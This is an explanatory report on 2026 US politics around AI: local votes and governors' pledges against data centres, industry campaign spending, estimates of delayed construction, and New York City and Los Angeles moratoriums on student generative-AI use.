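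It is also possible that most people in Harwood are happy with the data centre. Voters were not asked whether they were, so the measure's defeat is weak evidence either way. Mandan, another city in North Dakota, was due to hold a more direct vote on 15 December, on whether to prohibit data centres that would need 25 MW or more. Stark Power has proposed one there but has not started building it.

### The AI industry's campaign money

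AI companies and investors put money into the midterms through Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's main donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. The super PAC started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It and related groups spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona.

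One of its affiliates, Build American AI, concentrated on Ohio. According to an analysis by the news site DeSmog, cited by Ruddock, the group spent at least $2.54 million on television, or about 60 cents for each vote cast in Ohio's 2022 election for governor. That is little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on the state's 2024 Senate race, but far more than a residents' group in a place like Sunbury is likely to have.

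Ruddock concludes that the industry gained little from its spending. That is hard to dispute in Ohio, where data centres lost all 21 local votes and the Republican senator Jon Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had called him "the face of data centers". But nobody can say how much worse the industry would have done without the adverts. Local zoning votes are also not a good measure of Leading the Future's success, because its main aim is to elect politicians who favour light, national regulation of AI.

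Only Harwood's campaign defeated a restriction. The mayor and local businesses were its public faces, and its main argument was about the town's budget.

### Governors and utility regulators

Several candidates who had promised to pause data-centre construction won elections for governor on the same day:

- **Texas.** Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, defeated Greg Abbott after calling for a moratorium on new data centres until the state could pass laws "to protect Texans". Republicans still hold the state Senate by 19 seats to 12, so those laws will need their support.
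- **Georgia.** Keisha Lance Bottoms, also a Democrat, wants "a pause on all new construction".
- **Ohio.** Amy Acton, another Democrat, supports a "conditional moratorium" that would apply until data centres used union labour, paid all their utility costs and brought their own energy. She has not said whether she would impose it by executive order. Republicans kept both chambers of the legislature.
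- **Maine.** Hannah Pingree, who wants a pause, will replace Janet Mills, who vetoed one.

In nine states, the current or incoming governor has ordered or pledged a pause, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026). The 41% refers to capacity, and Thomas's company sells data on these projects. Thomas points out that the winners promised pauses and new rules, not bans, and that most would lift the pause once the rules were in place. Their pledges also concern new construction, so data centres already being built are less exposed.

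Georgia's voters also gave Democrats control of the state's Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996. Its five elected members set the terms on which Georgia Power, the main utility, supplies data centres. Democrats won two of the seats in special elections in 2025, when electricity bills were a central issue, and in November 2026 they kept both and won a third. The new majority may affect bills sooner than a new governor could, because the commission can change the terms for large customers without waiting for the legislature.

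### How much data centres mattered

The elections for governor are poor evidence of what voters think about data centres. Democrats did well almost everywhere in November and took control of both the US House and Senate, so a Democrat who promised a moratorium would have benefited from the national swing anyway. Ruddock thinks data centres were important but accepts that one issue rarely decides a statewide race. He mentions grocery prices, corruption and immigration enforcement among voters' other concerns.

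In Texas, for example, the issue's effect on the vote is hard to measure because people who wanted a pause on new data centres could have chosen either candidate. Abbott had frozen grid connections for new data centres in August and extended the pause to state permits in September. Hinojosa promised to go further, but her promise may have changed few votes. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing Democrats who campaigned on data centres with similar Democrats who did not, or by looking for a larger swing in areas near proposed sites.

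In an NBC exit poll reported by Whalen, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This is surprisingly high for an issue that hardly featured in the previous midterms. But voters can call any number of issues major, and the figure includes both supporters and opponents of data centres. It also combines data centres with AI in general, so it would include someone who was worried about losing their job to a chatbot but had no opinion about data centres.

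Georgia's commission elections are better evidence, because the commissioners' main job is to regulate utilities. But many Georgians were angry about their bills before they had heard of data centres, and the national swing helped Democrats in 2026.

The ballot measures isolate the issue much better, but the places that voted were not typical. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reported in September that residents' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 measures then known. People organise petitions where they are already upset, usually because a developer has proposed something nearby. A town that would welcome a data centre has no reason to hold a vote, so its residents' views are missing from the results. The 40 wins out of 41 therefore don't show that almost every American town would vote the same way.

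Selection does not fully explain the results, however. A few hundred signatures can put a question on the ballot, but a 70% majority requires much broader support. The votes took place during a general election, with record turnout in Ohio, so a small group of activists could not have won them with their own votes alone. The industry also lost on the questions that local officials, rather than petitioners, put on the ballot, including Wilmington's.

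In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres, according to Trapnell. Baker reported a similar share for the most successful charter amendments, although a temporary ban is easier to support than a permanent one. The Ohio towns that voted may not be much more hostile to data centres than the rest of the state.

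## How much construction the opposition has delayed

Opponents won almost every local vote on data centres in November 2026, but two research firms' estimates of how much construction they have delayed seem to conflict. Data Center Watch found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. In October SemiAnalysis, which forecasts data-centre construction, checked each project in areas with moratoriums and expected only three to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

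The Data Center Watch and SemiAnalysis figures can both be right. Data Center Watch adds up the value of announced projects, many of which were unlikely to open soon, and counts anything from a cancelled campus to a five-month delay. SemiAnalysis leaves out projects it thinks improbable, and its audit covers only moratoriums. Opponents have probably disrupted many proposals but very little of the construction due to finish by the end of 2027. They could have a much larger effect on construction due to finish in 2028.

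### Blocked projects and delayed ones

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

All four totals come from Data Center Watch. The first two periods overlap by three months, so their totals should not be added together. The firm described the first quarter of 2026 as roughly matching all of 2025, but the quarter had over 50% more projects and a lower total value. The average value per project fell from $3.3 billion to about $1.7 billion. Opponents may have turned to smaller projects, or the firm may have become better at finding them.

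The yearly totals also depend on a few very large proposals. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* reports $98 billion of disruption in a single quarter, which is 63% of the total for 2025. That total is uncertain because the *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* gives it as both $156 billion and $152 billion.

Data Center Watch's first study, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists every project and defines its terms. A project counts as blocked if the authorities refuse it a permit or the developer withdraws it because of opposition, and as delayed if its timetable has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. By these definitions, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion.

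More than three-quarters of the blocked total was one $14 billion project in Arizona. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 after residents objected to rezoning the land. Three months later Tract announced a similar project nearby, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal on a different site as a separate project, so it still counts the whole $14 billion as blocked, although the region may have lost little or no construction.

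Some delays were short. In Santa Clara, California, a developer lost a planning commission vote, appealed to the city council and won five months later. Others were more serious. The $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, made up more than half of the delayed total and faced at least three lawsuits. By June 2026, Compass, one of its two developers, had withdrawn.

Fewer projects are cancelled outright. The news outlet Heatmap, which also sells data on projects, counted two cancellations after local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the number at more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Most of the 75 projects that Data Center Watch counted for that quarter were therefore probably delayed rather than cancelled. Opposition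 can also fail completely, as in Saline, Michigan, where construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after residents voted against it.

TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch began tracking in the second quarter of 2026 were disrupted that quarter. That share is probably too high for the industry as a whole, because Data Center Watch looks for opposition and is more likely to notice a project when someone objects to it. According to Gizmodo, Heatmap found that local people were contesting at least 99 of 770 planned projects, or 13%.

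### Converting dollars into gigawatts

The Saline project, designed for 1.4 GW, comes to about $11 billion per GW. Two Virginia projects on Data Center Watch's first list, of 300 MW and 50 MW, come to $10 billion per GW. At those prices, $130 billion would pay for between 11 and 13 GW. The conversion is rough because announced values do not all include the same things. For the Santa Clara project, for example, the firm used the $79 million the developer had paid for the property as the project's value.

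Developers had disclosed plans for 241 GW of US data centres by the end of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy cited by the American Public Power Association. In the first quarter of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed projects equal to about 5% of that capacity. But only a third of the 241 GW was under active development, and Wood Mackenzie's Ben Hertz-Shargel told Fortune (2026) that many of the other projects would never be built.

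Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that opponents often stop projects that were unlikely to go ahead anyway, but rarely slow those that are funded and already under way. They found that nearly all the withdrawn proposals and rejected rezonings concerned projects with no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid.

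### Why most moratoriums delay so little

SemiAnalysis found about 21 GW of planned data centres in areas with local moratoriums, and expected about 2.3 GW of that, or 11%, to be delayed. It expected 38 GW of data centres to open across the US in 2027. The delayed projects equal 6% of that 38 GW, although some of them may not have been due in 2027. Its audit left out the Texas permit freeze, which is much larger than any local pause.

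In September, SemiAnalysis had estimated that 1.5 GW out of roughly 20 GW faced delay. The higher October figure means that either moratoriums had become somewhat more effective within about a month or the firm had found something it had missed. The October figure covers only three projects, so another 1 GW campus would raise it by over 40%.

Tom's Hardware summarised the reason for the low figure by saying that most moratoriums miss "the site, the permit, or the timeline":

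- **The site.** Many places pause construction before anyone wants to build there. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium without having received a proposal, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Maine's vetoed moratorium would have covered a whole state, but SemiAnalysis knew of less than 5 MW planned there. (It may have left out the Jay project as too speculative.)
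- **The permit.** A project may already have the approval that the town has stopped issuing, or the moratorium may exempt it.
- **The timeline.** A data centre can take more than four years from the purchase of land to opening. A 12-month pause can end before the developer needs the permit.

The audit understates what opponents have achieved in at least two ways. It covers only moratoriums, but most of the projects on Data Center Watch's first list ran into refused rezonings, lawsuits or hostile hearings. It also cannot count projects that were never proposed. Independence County, Arkansas, for example, has a moratorium through 2031, and developers who hear of it will presumably look elsewhere without saying so publicly.

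Both firms sell their research. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and offers reports on the political risks to data centres, including one priced at $2,500. Customers have more reason to buy these reports if opposition looks serious. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to technology companies, energy companies and investors, and benefits when rival estimates look careless. Only paying customers can see the detailed project lists behind the 2026 figures, so outsiders cannot compare the two firms' lists project by project.

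### Grid connections, equipment and other causes

Data Center Watch warns against blaming opposition alone for a delay, since projects also depend on utilities, regulators, financial incentives and market conditions. Sightline Climate, a firm that sells data on energy projects, estimated in February 2026 that 30–50% of the 140 data centres due that year would be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) attributes the delays to limited power, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that up to 11 GW of the 16 GW due showed no sign of construction, which usually takes 12 to 18 months.

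Knuhtsen and colleagues think Sightline took unrealistic announcements at face value. Sightline found only about 5 GW under construction in the United States for 2026, while SemiAnalysis, using satellite images, found more than that at the sites of just two companies. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for the data centres that the largest technology companies build themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent. If SemiAnalysis is right, delays from all causes had little effect on what would open in 2026, and opposition could account for only part of that effect.

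The grid seems to be the larger obstacle to new projects. Developers added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter, and Wood Mackenzie attributed the fall to queues for grid connections. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, concludes that power and other constraints are delaying more projects than moratoriums are. None of these sources estimates how much lost time or capacity each cause accounts for, and the causes overlap.

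In March 2026, New Mexico regulators postponed their decision on a data-centre project in Doña Ana County by three months and ordered a public hearing. They cited about 7,155 comments and the developers' plan to change the application. The project, by Oracle and the developer STACK, was to generate its own electricity with two groups of gas turbines. The developers had asked for a limit on each group's nitrogen oxide emissions just below the 250 tons a year at which stricter rules apply. The regulators calculated that one group could emit up to 521 tons a year and the other up to 388.

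Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons, but it still needed a new gas pipeline. New Mexico's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Federal staff objected that the state's historic-preservation office had not approved the route, and environmental groups joined the case. In June SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for the first power from 2027 to 2029, while Oracle still promised to deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Opponents slowed several of these steps, but the project would have had trouble with its pipeline and its emissions anyway, so researchers could reasonably disagree about whether to count it as a victory for the opposition or a failure of planning.

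Elsewhere, opposition from residents causes what looks like a grid problem. A $165 million data centre near Alexandria, Virginia, won initial county approval in 2024 but needed a substation and power lines close to homes, which its opponents then fought.

Despite these obstacles, data-centre construction reached a record in the first half of 2026, according to a study by CBRE (Vincent, 2026). CBRE, a property company that earns money from data-centre deals, now lists local approvals alongside power and fibre-optic connections as a limit on where companies can build.

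### Why 2028 is more exposed than 2027

A halt to permits most affects projects that have not started construction. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) calculate that 33.8 GW of data-centre capacity is due to open in 2027 in the 20 states with the most construction, and that about three-quarters of it is already being built. SemiAnalysis expects another 62.2 GW nationwide in 2028, most of which is not yet under construction.

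Analysts have published several estimates of how much construction state pauses could delay:

| Source and date in 2026 | Estimate | What it covers | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, August | 20% of the US pipeline | Projects at risk of delay from the Texas pause | Energy research |
| Barkin and colleagues, 1 November | 5.7 to 30 GW | Capacity due in 2028 in states that might have a governor who favours a pause | Construction forecasts |
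| Thomas, 4 November | 158.6 GW, or 41% of planned capacity | All planned projects in nine states whose current or next governor has ordered or promised a pause | Data on energy and data-centre projects |

*Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) reported the BloombergNEF estimate three days after Governor Abbott froze grid connections and before he extended the freeze to state permits. Thomas, of Cleanview, counts 88.4 GW of planned data centres in Texas, about 23% of his national total. The two figures are close because both mostly reflect how much developers have announced in Texas. Each is an upper limit on how much construction the freeze could delay, not a forecast.

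The estimate from Barkin and colleagues is smaller mainly because it covers a single year and excludes improbable projects. They published it two days before the election. The low figure assumed that the less restrictive candidate would win in every state, and the high figure assumed that every candidate who wanted a pause would win. Texas accounts for about 18 GW of the capacity they expect in 2028, close to 30% of the total. Gina Hinojosa's victory there would alone raise the low figure to roughly 24 GW, so the election result was much nearer to the worst case for developers.

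How much of this capacity opens late depends on how long the pauses last. The Texas grid operator aims to finish its audit of proposed data centres by 10 December 2026. If the state then started issuing permits again, some developers could make up the lost time. Hinojosa wants to wait for new laws, which the legislature could pass in its session from 12 January to 31 May 2027. A permit freeze that began in September would last about eight months if it ended with the session, and close to a year if it continued until the laws took effect. Barkin and colleagues call a long freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their forecast.

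They worry less about politicians who would attach conditions to new data centres, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change a cooling system and still build. Opponents can win such changes without delaying construction. For example, Amazon's cloud business and Google have begun to give up the non-disclosure agreements that angered residents in many towns.

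## Student AI bans in New York City and Los Angeles

A school district can restrict generative AI much faster than a town can stop a data centre, because it already controls its pupils' school devices and software. On 2 September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles each announced a moratorium on student use of generative AI for the 2026–27 school year. Together they cover nearly a million children, about 2% of American public school pupils. New York's moratorium followed months of public argument, but Los Angeles's surprised even members of the elected school board.

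### New York City's abandoned draft

New York parents had begun to organise by late 2025. Haimson's petition *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* asked Mayor-elect Zohran Mamdani to sign no new contracts for AI products for two years, and to stop the city's existing use of student-facing AI, including AI built into the curriculum. Lincoln Restler, a city council member, received dozens of complaints from parents whose children were learning to read by talking to AI programs. Restler said their school's teachers and principal had not wanted the programs either, according to the transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026).

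In March 2026 New York City's school system, which has about 900,000 pupils, proposed guidelines that forbade some uses of AI, allowed others and put the rest in a "yellow" category that called for caution. Mills Rodrigo (2026) explains in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that almost all student use was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. The rules could therefore have varied between classrooms.

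*Mamdani to New York City kids* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in June a majority of the City Council signed a letter asking for an immediate two-year pause, and that parents, teachers and artists rallied at City Hall for the same thing. Kamar Samuels, the city's schools chancellor, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". The school system also paused its software purchases over the summer.

Campaigners had asked for a two-year moratorium but got one year. Mamdani said a year would give the city time to evaluate the policy, and that the city could extend the moratorium if the results supported it.

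### What New York still allows

The moratorium covers every grade from 2-K, a programme for two-year-olds, to eighth grade, when most pupils turn 14. That is nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). They cannot use software with student-facing generative AI at school. The city is switching off the AI in more than 38 products, including the reading tutor Amira, and will remove any product whose AI it cannot switch off. It also bars companion chatbots, which offer pupils emotional support, in all grades.

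High schools have looser rules. Every high-school pupil must take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, its biases and its risks. Pupils on career courses can use the AI tools their training requires, if a teacher supervises. The city also approved five pilots for up to 50,000 pupils, roughly one in six high-school pupils. A school can run them in at most five classes, and each pupil can take part in only one.

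| Pilot | What pupils do with it | Planned use |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Practise close reading and using evidence in English | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in maths | 20 minutes a week, never for homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise with texts or videos chosen by the teacher | 10–20 minutes, once or twice a week |
| Playlab | Work with an application made for the assignment, and check its output for bias | 45 minutes a week, for two assignments a term |
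| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop an AI project about a local problem | One lesson a week for a semester |

Mamdani stressed that none of these programs is a chatbot. That may be less of a safeguard than it sounds, because one of the city's criteria favoured applications that let teachers build their own AI tools for pupils.

Teachers in all grades can still use AI to plan lessons and do administrative work. They cannot use it for grading, monitoring behaviour or deciding which pupils to promote, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. The policy has exceptions for disabled pupils and those learning English.

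The Technology in Schools Coalition, a group of students, parents, educators and outside experts, will recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027, but it may not have much evidence by then. The city plans only a "limited" evaluation of the pilots, and it reviews software for privacy and security but not yet for whether it helps pupils learn. The moratorium also began in every elementary and middle school at once, so researchers have no similar schools in the city to compare them with. If test scores change, it will be hard to tell whether AI played a part, especially as the city introduced screen-time limits at the same time.

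### How Los Angeles surprised its own school board

Los Angeles had been one of the districts most enthusiastic about AI. In March 2024 it launched "Ed", a chatbot meant to give each pupil personal guidance. About three months later AllHere, the start-up that built it, ran short of money and furloughed most of its staff, and the district took the chatbot offline. Federal prosecutors later charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors.

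The district continued to allow AI after Ed failed. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive, a trade news site, that pupils aged 13 or over could use approved tools once they had completed lessons on digital citizenship and reviewed the district's rules.

The moratorium grew out of a campaign about screen use. In April 2026 the Los Angeles school board unanimously ordered limits on screen time by grade, a ban on devices in first grade and below, and a ban on pupils choosing their own YouTube videos, according to Langreo and Prothero (2026), in *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use*. The board approved the detailed policy in June. The device ban for the youngest children took effect when school began in August, and the limits were due to extend to the other elementary grades in November and to older pupils later in the year, according to Michigan Public's *The school year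 begins in LA with one big change* (2026).

The June policy did not limit AI, but the board set up a committee, including three of its seven members, to study the technology. At the committee's first meeting, on 2 September, senior administrators revealed that they had already blocked generative AI for all students on district devices. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that they acted on their own authority, in keeping with the screen-time vote.

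Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, had thought the previous year's rules still applied. Neither she nor Nick Melvoin, another member, objected to the restriction itself, but Melvoin was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board". Parents from the group Schools Beyond Screens, who had come to demand a moratorium, had to change their speeches at the podium, and one thanked the district instead.

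The committee has to recommend rules for students' future use of AI by the end of the 2026–27 school year. Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* lists meetings from 9 December through 7 April 2027. Yu (2026) reports in *LAUSD wants to hear from parents about how the district should use AI* that the district announced in November that it would survey parents, students and staff first.

### The two moratoriums compared

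| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils covered | Nearly 600,000, from age two to eighth grade | About 378,000, in all grades |
| What pupils cannot use | Any software with student-facing generative AI, at school | Generative AI on district laptops and tablets |
| Exceptions for pupils | Assistive technology and tools for English learners | None reported |
| Teachers | May use AI, but not for grading | May use AI |
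| Duration | The 2026–27 school year | The 2026–27 school year |
| Who decided | The mayor and the chancellor, after public consultation | Senior administrators, without a board vote |
| Next step | Coalition's report in April 2027 | Committee's recommendations by the end of the school year |

Los Angeles is much stricter with teenagers than New York is. A 17-year-old in New York must take lessons about AI and might use it in class every week, while one in Los Angeles cannot open it on a school laptop. But New York is stricter about the software that schools buy, since a company that cannot switch off its AI could lose its place in classrooms for younger students. Administrators in Los Angeles could presumably lift their moratorium as easily as they imposed it, because they do not need a vote to do so.

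Both districts had restricted AI before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York did in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland, California, soon did the same. The districts were reacting quickly to one website that could do pupils' homework. New York dropped its block after about four months, when David Banks, then the chancellor, blamed it on "knee-jerk fear". By August 2023 Los Angeles was also considering looser rules.

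The 2026 moratoriums cover a whole category of software, and their supporters want to protect children's privacy and ability to think for themselves, as well as prevent cheating. Each district now has a deadline for deciding what comes next, and organised parents will be watching. Mills Rodrigo expects any attempt to loosen the rules to meet opposition, which the 2023 reversals mostly did not face.

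### Phones, homes and AI that schools cannot switch off

Los Angeles uses a web filter called Lightspeed, which blocks any website or app it classes as an AI tool. The filter also works on a pupil's own laptop if they are signed in to their district account. A pupil who signs out can still use ChatGPT for homework. When the district announced the moratorium, it had no policy on pupils' use of their own devices.

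New York has the same problem. A reporter told Samuels that pupils were using AI at home to cheat and asked how teachers could spot it. Samuels said the city would keep supporting teachers and talking to parents, but did not name a tool for detecting AI use. New York State already bans phones during the school day, which helps in the classroom but not at home. Teachers can't control how pupils write essays at home, so schools that want to see unaided work have to set more of it in class.

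AI built into ordinary software also complicates the bans. Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford University, points out that generative AI now helps with slide layouts, translation, reading text aloud and predicting the next word of a message. He predicts that the rules will run into "weird, unexpected edge cases" (Klein, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*). Lee thinks that when districts talk about a ban, they mostly mean chatbots and tools that do pupils' work for them.

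Kelly Clancy, who leads the New York group Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, says it is "a lazy argument" to give up on a ban because AI is everywhere. She also thinks restrictions push companies to remove the worst features. New York's policy will test that idea, since suppliers have a strong reason to add an off switch if the country's largest school system won't use products without one.

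Google is the hardest company for schools to avoid. Its search engine shows AI summaries above the ordinary results, and Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* explained in August 2026 that nobody, including administrators, could turn off the AI in Google's search. The group, which reviews technology for families, found that the search features completed all 180 homework assignments the group gave them. Google called the tests "ambiguous and contrived", according to PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*. That objection is weak for the homework tests, because children do type homework questions into search engines.

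Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with the summaries, though pupils would still see them. Amanda Kordeliski, president of the American Association of School Librarians, said in K-12 Dive that many other districts have removed pupils' ability to converse with the summaries.

In August Google also opened the Gemini chatbot in Google Classroom, its widely used platform for schoolwork, to pupils of all ages, having previously limited it to those aged 18 or over. The chatbot stayed off in districts that had already disabled Gemini for pupils, according to *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026). Google had announced the change in June and argued that schools had time to prepare, but at least one Ohio principal learned about it from a news story. Other companies were more cautious. Microsoft kept Copilot off by default for pupils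 and required them to be at least 13, while Anthropic barred minors from using Claude.

In November Google announced that schools would have to opt in to AI if they wanted to use its search engine at all. Yu (2026) reports in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* that Los Angeles was reviewing the announcement. Education Week describes the plan as an "on/off" switch. It would give districts the control they had lacked, but a district that kept AI off would have to find another search engine for its students.

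### The organisers and what they ask for

The campaigns in both cities are mostly local, but national groups supply them with ready-made policies. The best known is a five-year pause on generative AI from pre-kindergarten through 12th grade. Fairplay, a child advocacy group, led a coalition of doctors, child-development experts and advocacy groups that called for the pause in April 2026. Gioino reports that more than 250 experts and organisations had joined the coalition.

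Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* sets out three pages of rules that a school board could adopt. A district would have three months to stop using generative AI products with pupils and switch off AI features in other software, and it would have to let existing contracts expire. A pupil could still use AI if a disability plan required it or a healthcare provider said in writing that it was necessary. An administrator could approve other uses only where pupils could not meet a specific curriculum goal without AI.

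New York's policy resembles Fairplay's model policy for younger children but not for teenagers. Pupils can learn maths without Edia, so that pilot would almost certainly fail Fairplay's test. The model policy also covers staff tools that process pupils' data, whereas New York's March guidance lets teachers use AI, with caution, to analyse such data. Fairplay leaves pupils' use of AI outside school-approved products to each school's handbook.

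The AI Moratorium for NYC Schools (AIM) coalition, a group of local organisations that includes a caucus of members of the city's teachers' union, led the campaign in New York. The coalition was pleased with the September policy but still objects to the pilots, the loose limits on staff and the lack of measures for judging AI tools. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the caucus, wants the next policy to protect high-school pupils too, because she worries about teenagers using chatbots as therapists.

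In its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026), the 117,000-member Massachusetts Teachers Association calls for a moratorium on all student-facing generative AI in the state's schools. The toolkit includes sample resolutions for school boards and a leaflet from the Somerville Educators' Union. In the leaflet, the union warns of lost jobs and bigger workloads and argues that AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining. If that is right, a union could slow the use of AI through contract talks even where the school board wants more of it.

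The Massachusetts union also calls AI literacy, which New York made compulsory in high schools, "a Trojan Horse". The American Federation of Teachers, one of the two big national unions, is less hostile to AI. In 2025 it agreed to open a centre to train teachers in AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its president, Randi Weingarten, still supported New York's moratorium in a statement.

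Campaigners in Chicago used the city's school board election to seek support for a three-year moratorium on AI in classrooms. By early September, about half the candidates had signed a pledge calling for one, according to Sequeira (2026), in *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use*. The board elected in November cannot act on the pledge until it takes office in January 2027.

### Work, inequality and disabled pupils

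Business leaders argue that children need to learn to use AI because employers will expect it. More than 250 chief executives, including those of Microsoft and IBM, signed a letter calling for compulsory computer science and AI education in every US high school. Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC, credited the city with listening to all sides but wanted high-school pupils to have more than an hour a week with AI career tools.

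This argument is much stronger for teenagers than for small children. A child who started kindergarten in 2026 will normally finish high school in 2039, and ChatGPT was not yet four years old when the moratoriums began. The AI tools that child uses at work will probably have little in common with a reading tutor from 2026. But a 17-year-old in Los Angeles might start a job within a year. New York seems to have accepted this distinction, since nearly all the pupil AI use it still allows is in high school.

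Jean-Claude Brizard, a former New York principal who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, argues that the ban will widen inequality because richer children will learn to use AI at home while poorer ones miss out. Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*, reports that Brizard called the policy a "knee-jerk reaction", almost the same phrase Banks used about the 2023 block.

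Alpha School, a private school near City Hall, charges close to $65,000 a year and teaches academic subjects for two hours a day with AI tutoring software. The investor Bill Ackman has promoted it as a breakthrough. Alpha says its pupils rank in the top 1–2% nationally, but it does not have to report results to the state, and children from families who can pay that much tend to do well anyway.

The ban does not necessarily cut poorer children off from AI. Michael Martin, the principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, said nearly all his pupils could access Gemini on their phones. The ban does take away practice with a teacher who can explain when an answer is wrong, and children whose parents cannot do this at home lose the most. Whether this matters for eight-year-olds depends on whether AI helps them learn, and the research on that is mixed.

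New York makes an exception for disabled pupils, who have the best case for one. Schools must provide any technology named in a pupil's special-education or accommodation plan, regardless of the AI rules. Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, gave the example of a pupil with severe cerebral palsy who types by moving their eyes. Eye-tracking does not depend on generative AI, so a harder case would be a pupil with dyslexia who uses a chatbot to simplify a difficult text. The city says disabled pupils will also keep other tools they need, and that teachers can discuss these with the school's coordinator. Children still waiting for a diagnosis have less protection.

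News reports about the Los Angeles moratorium did not mention similar exceptions. Federal law requires the district to provide any technology listed in a disabled pupil's plan, but pupils learning English might lose translation software if the filter classes it as AI.

### Other districts and states

Most large districts were more permissive than New York and Los Angeles in September 2026. Smaller districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington had blocked or limited tools such as ChatGPT, though some allowed approved products under a teacher's supervision. In June the school board in Broward County, Florida, considered pausing a plan to require teachers to use MagicSchool AI, according to ROCK 94.5's *Broward School Board Considers Pausing AI-powered Educational Program* (2026).

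Chicago and Houston chose guidelines instead of bans, writing guidebooks with help from AI for Education, a company that has worked with more than 40 districts. Houston also opened nine schools designed to prepare pupils for an "AI-enabled world" and may extend the model to as many as 100 by 2031, according to Tech Policy Press' *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K12 School Year*. Ohio requires every district to have an AI policy but lets each one decide what it says.

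Utah restricted some uses of AI in schools while expanding pupils' access to it. Its legislature banned schools from using AI to grade work or make high-stakes decisions about pupils, and limited screen time. But the Utah State Board of Education announced in *USBE adopts Gemini for Education to enhance student learning and teacher support* that Google's Gemini would be available to all of the state's roughly 680,000 pupils from the 2026–27 school year, though districts can decline it. The two policies are compatible, since the law restricts how schools judge pupils and Gemini is mainly a tool for lessons, but they show that a state's rules on screens are a poor guide to its view of AI.

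Six other states, some run by Republicans and some by Democrats, also passed laws in 2026 on school devices and digital tools. In New York, Assembly member Robert Carroll has introduced a bill that would extend restrictions similar to the city's to the whole state.

The federal government has not tried to stop these restrictions. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to promote AI in schools, but in May 2026 the surgeon general's office recommended less screen time. In August the Department of Education warned schools not to confuse educational software with consumer technology, but accepted that limits on devices were ultimately a local decision.

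## Whether AI use harms learning

Supporters of the school moratoriums argue mainly that pupils who use AI learn less. Experiments support this for pupils who use AI to produce their answers, but not for AI tutors in general. Researchers have barely studied children as young as most of those covered by New York City's moratorium.

A pupil can do better work with a tool but learn less from doing it. Suppose two pupils practise equations, one alone and one with a chatbot. The first gets five out of ten right and the second gets nine. A week later they take a test without help, and the first scores six and the second four. The chatbot improved the second pupil's assisted performance (how well they did while using it) but reduced their retained learning (what they could still do without it). This can happen because pupils learn partly from the effort of finding the next step.

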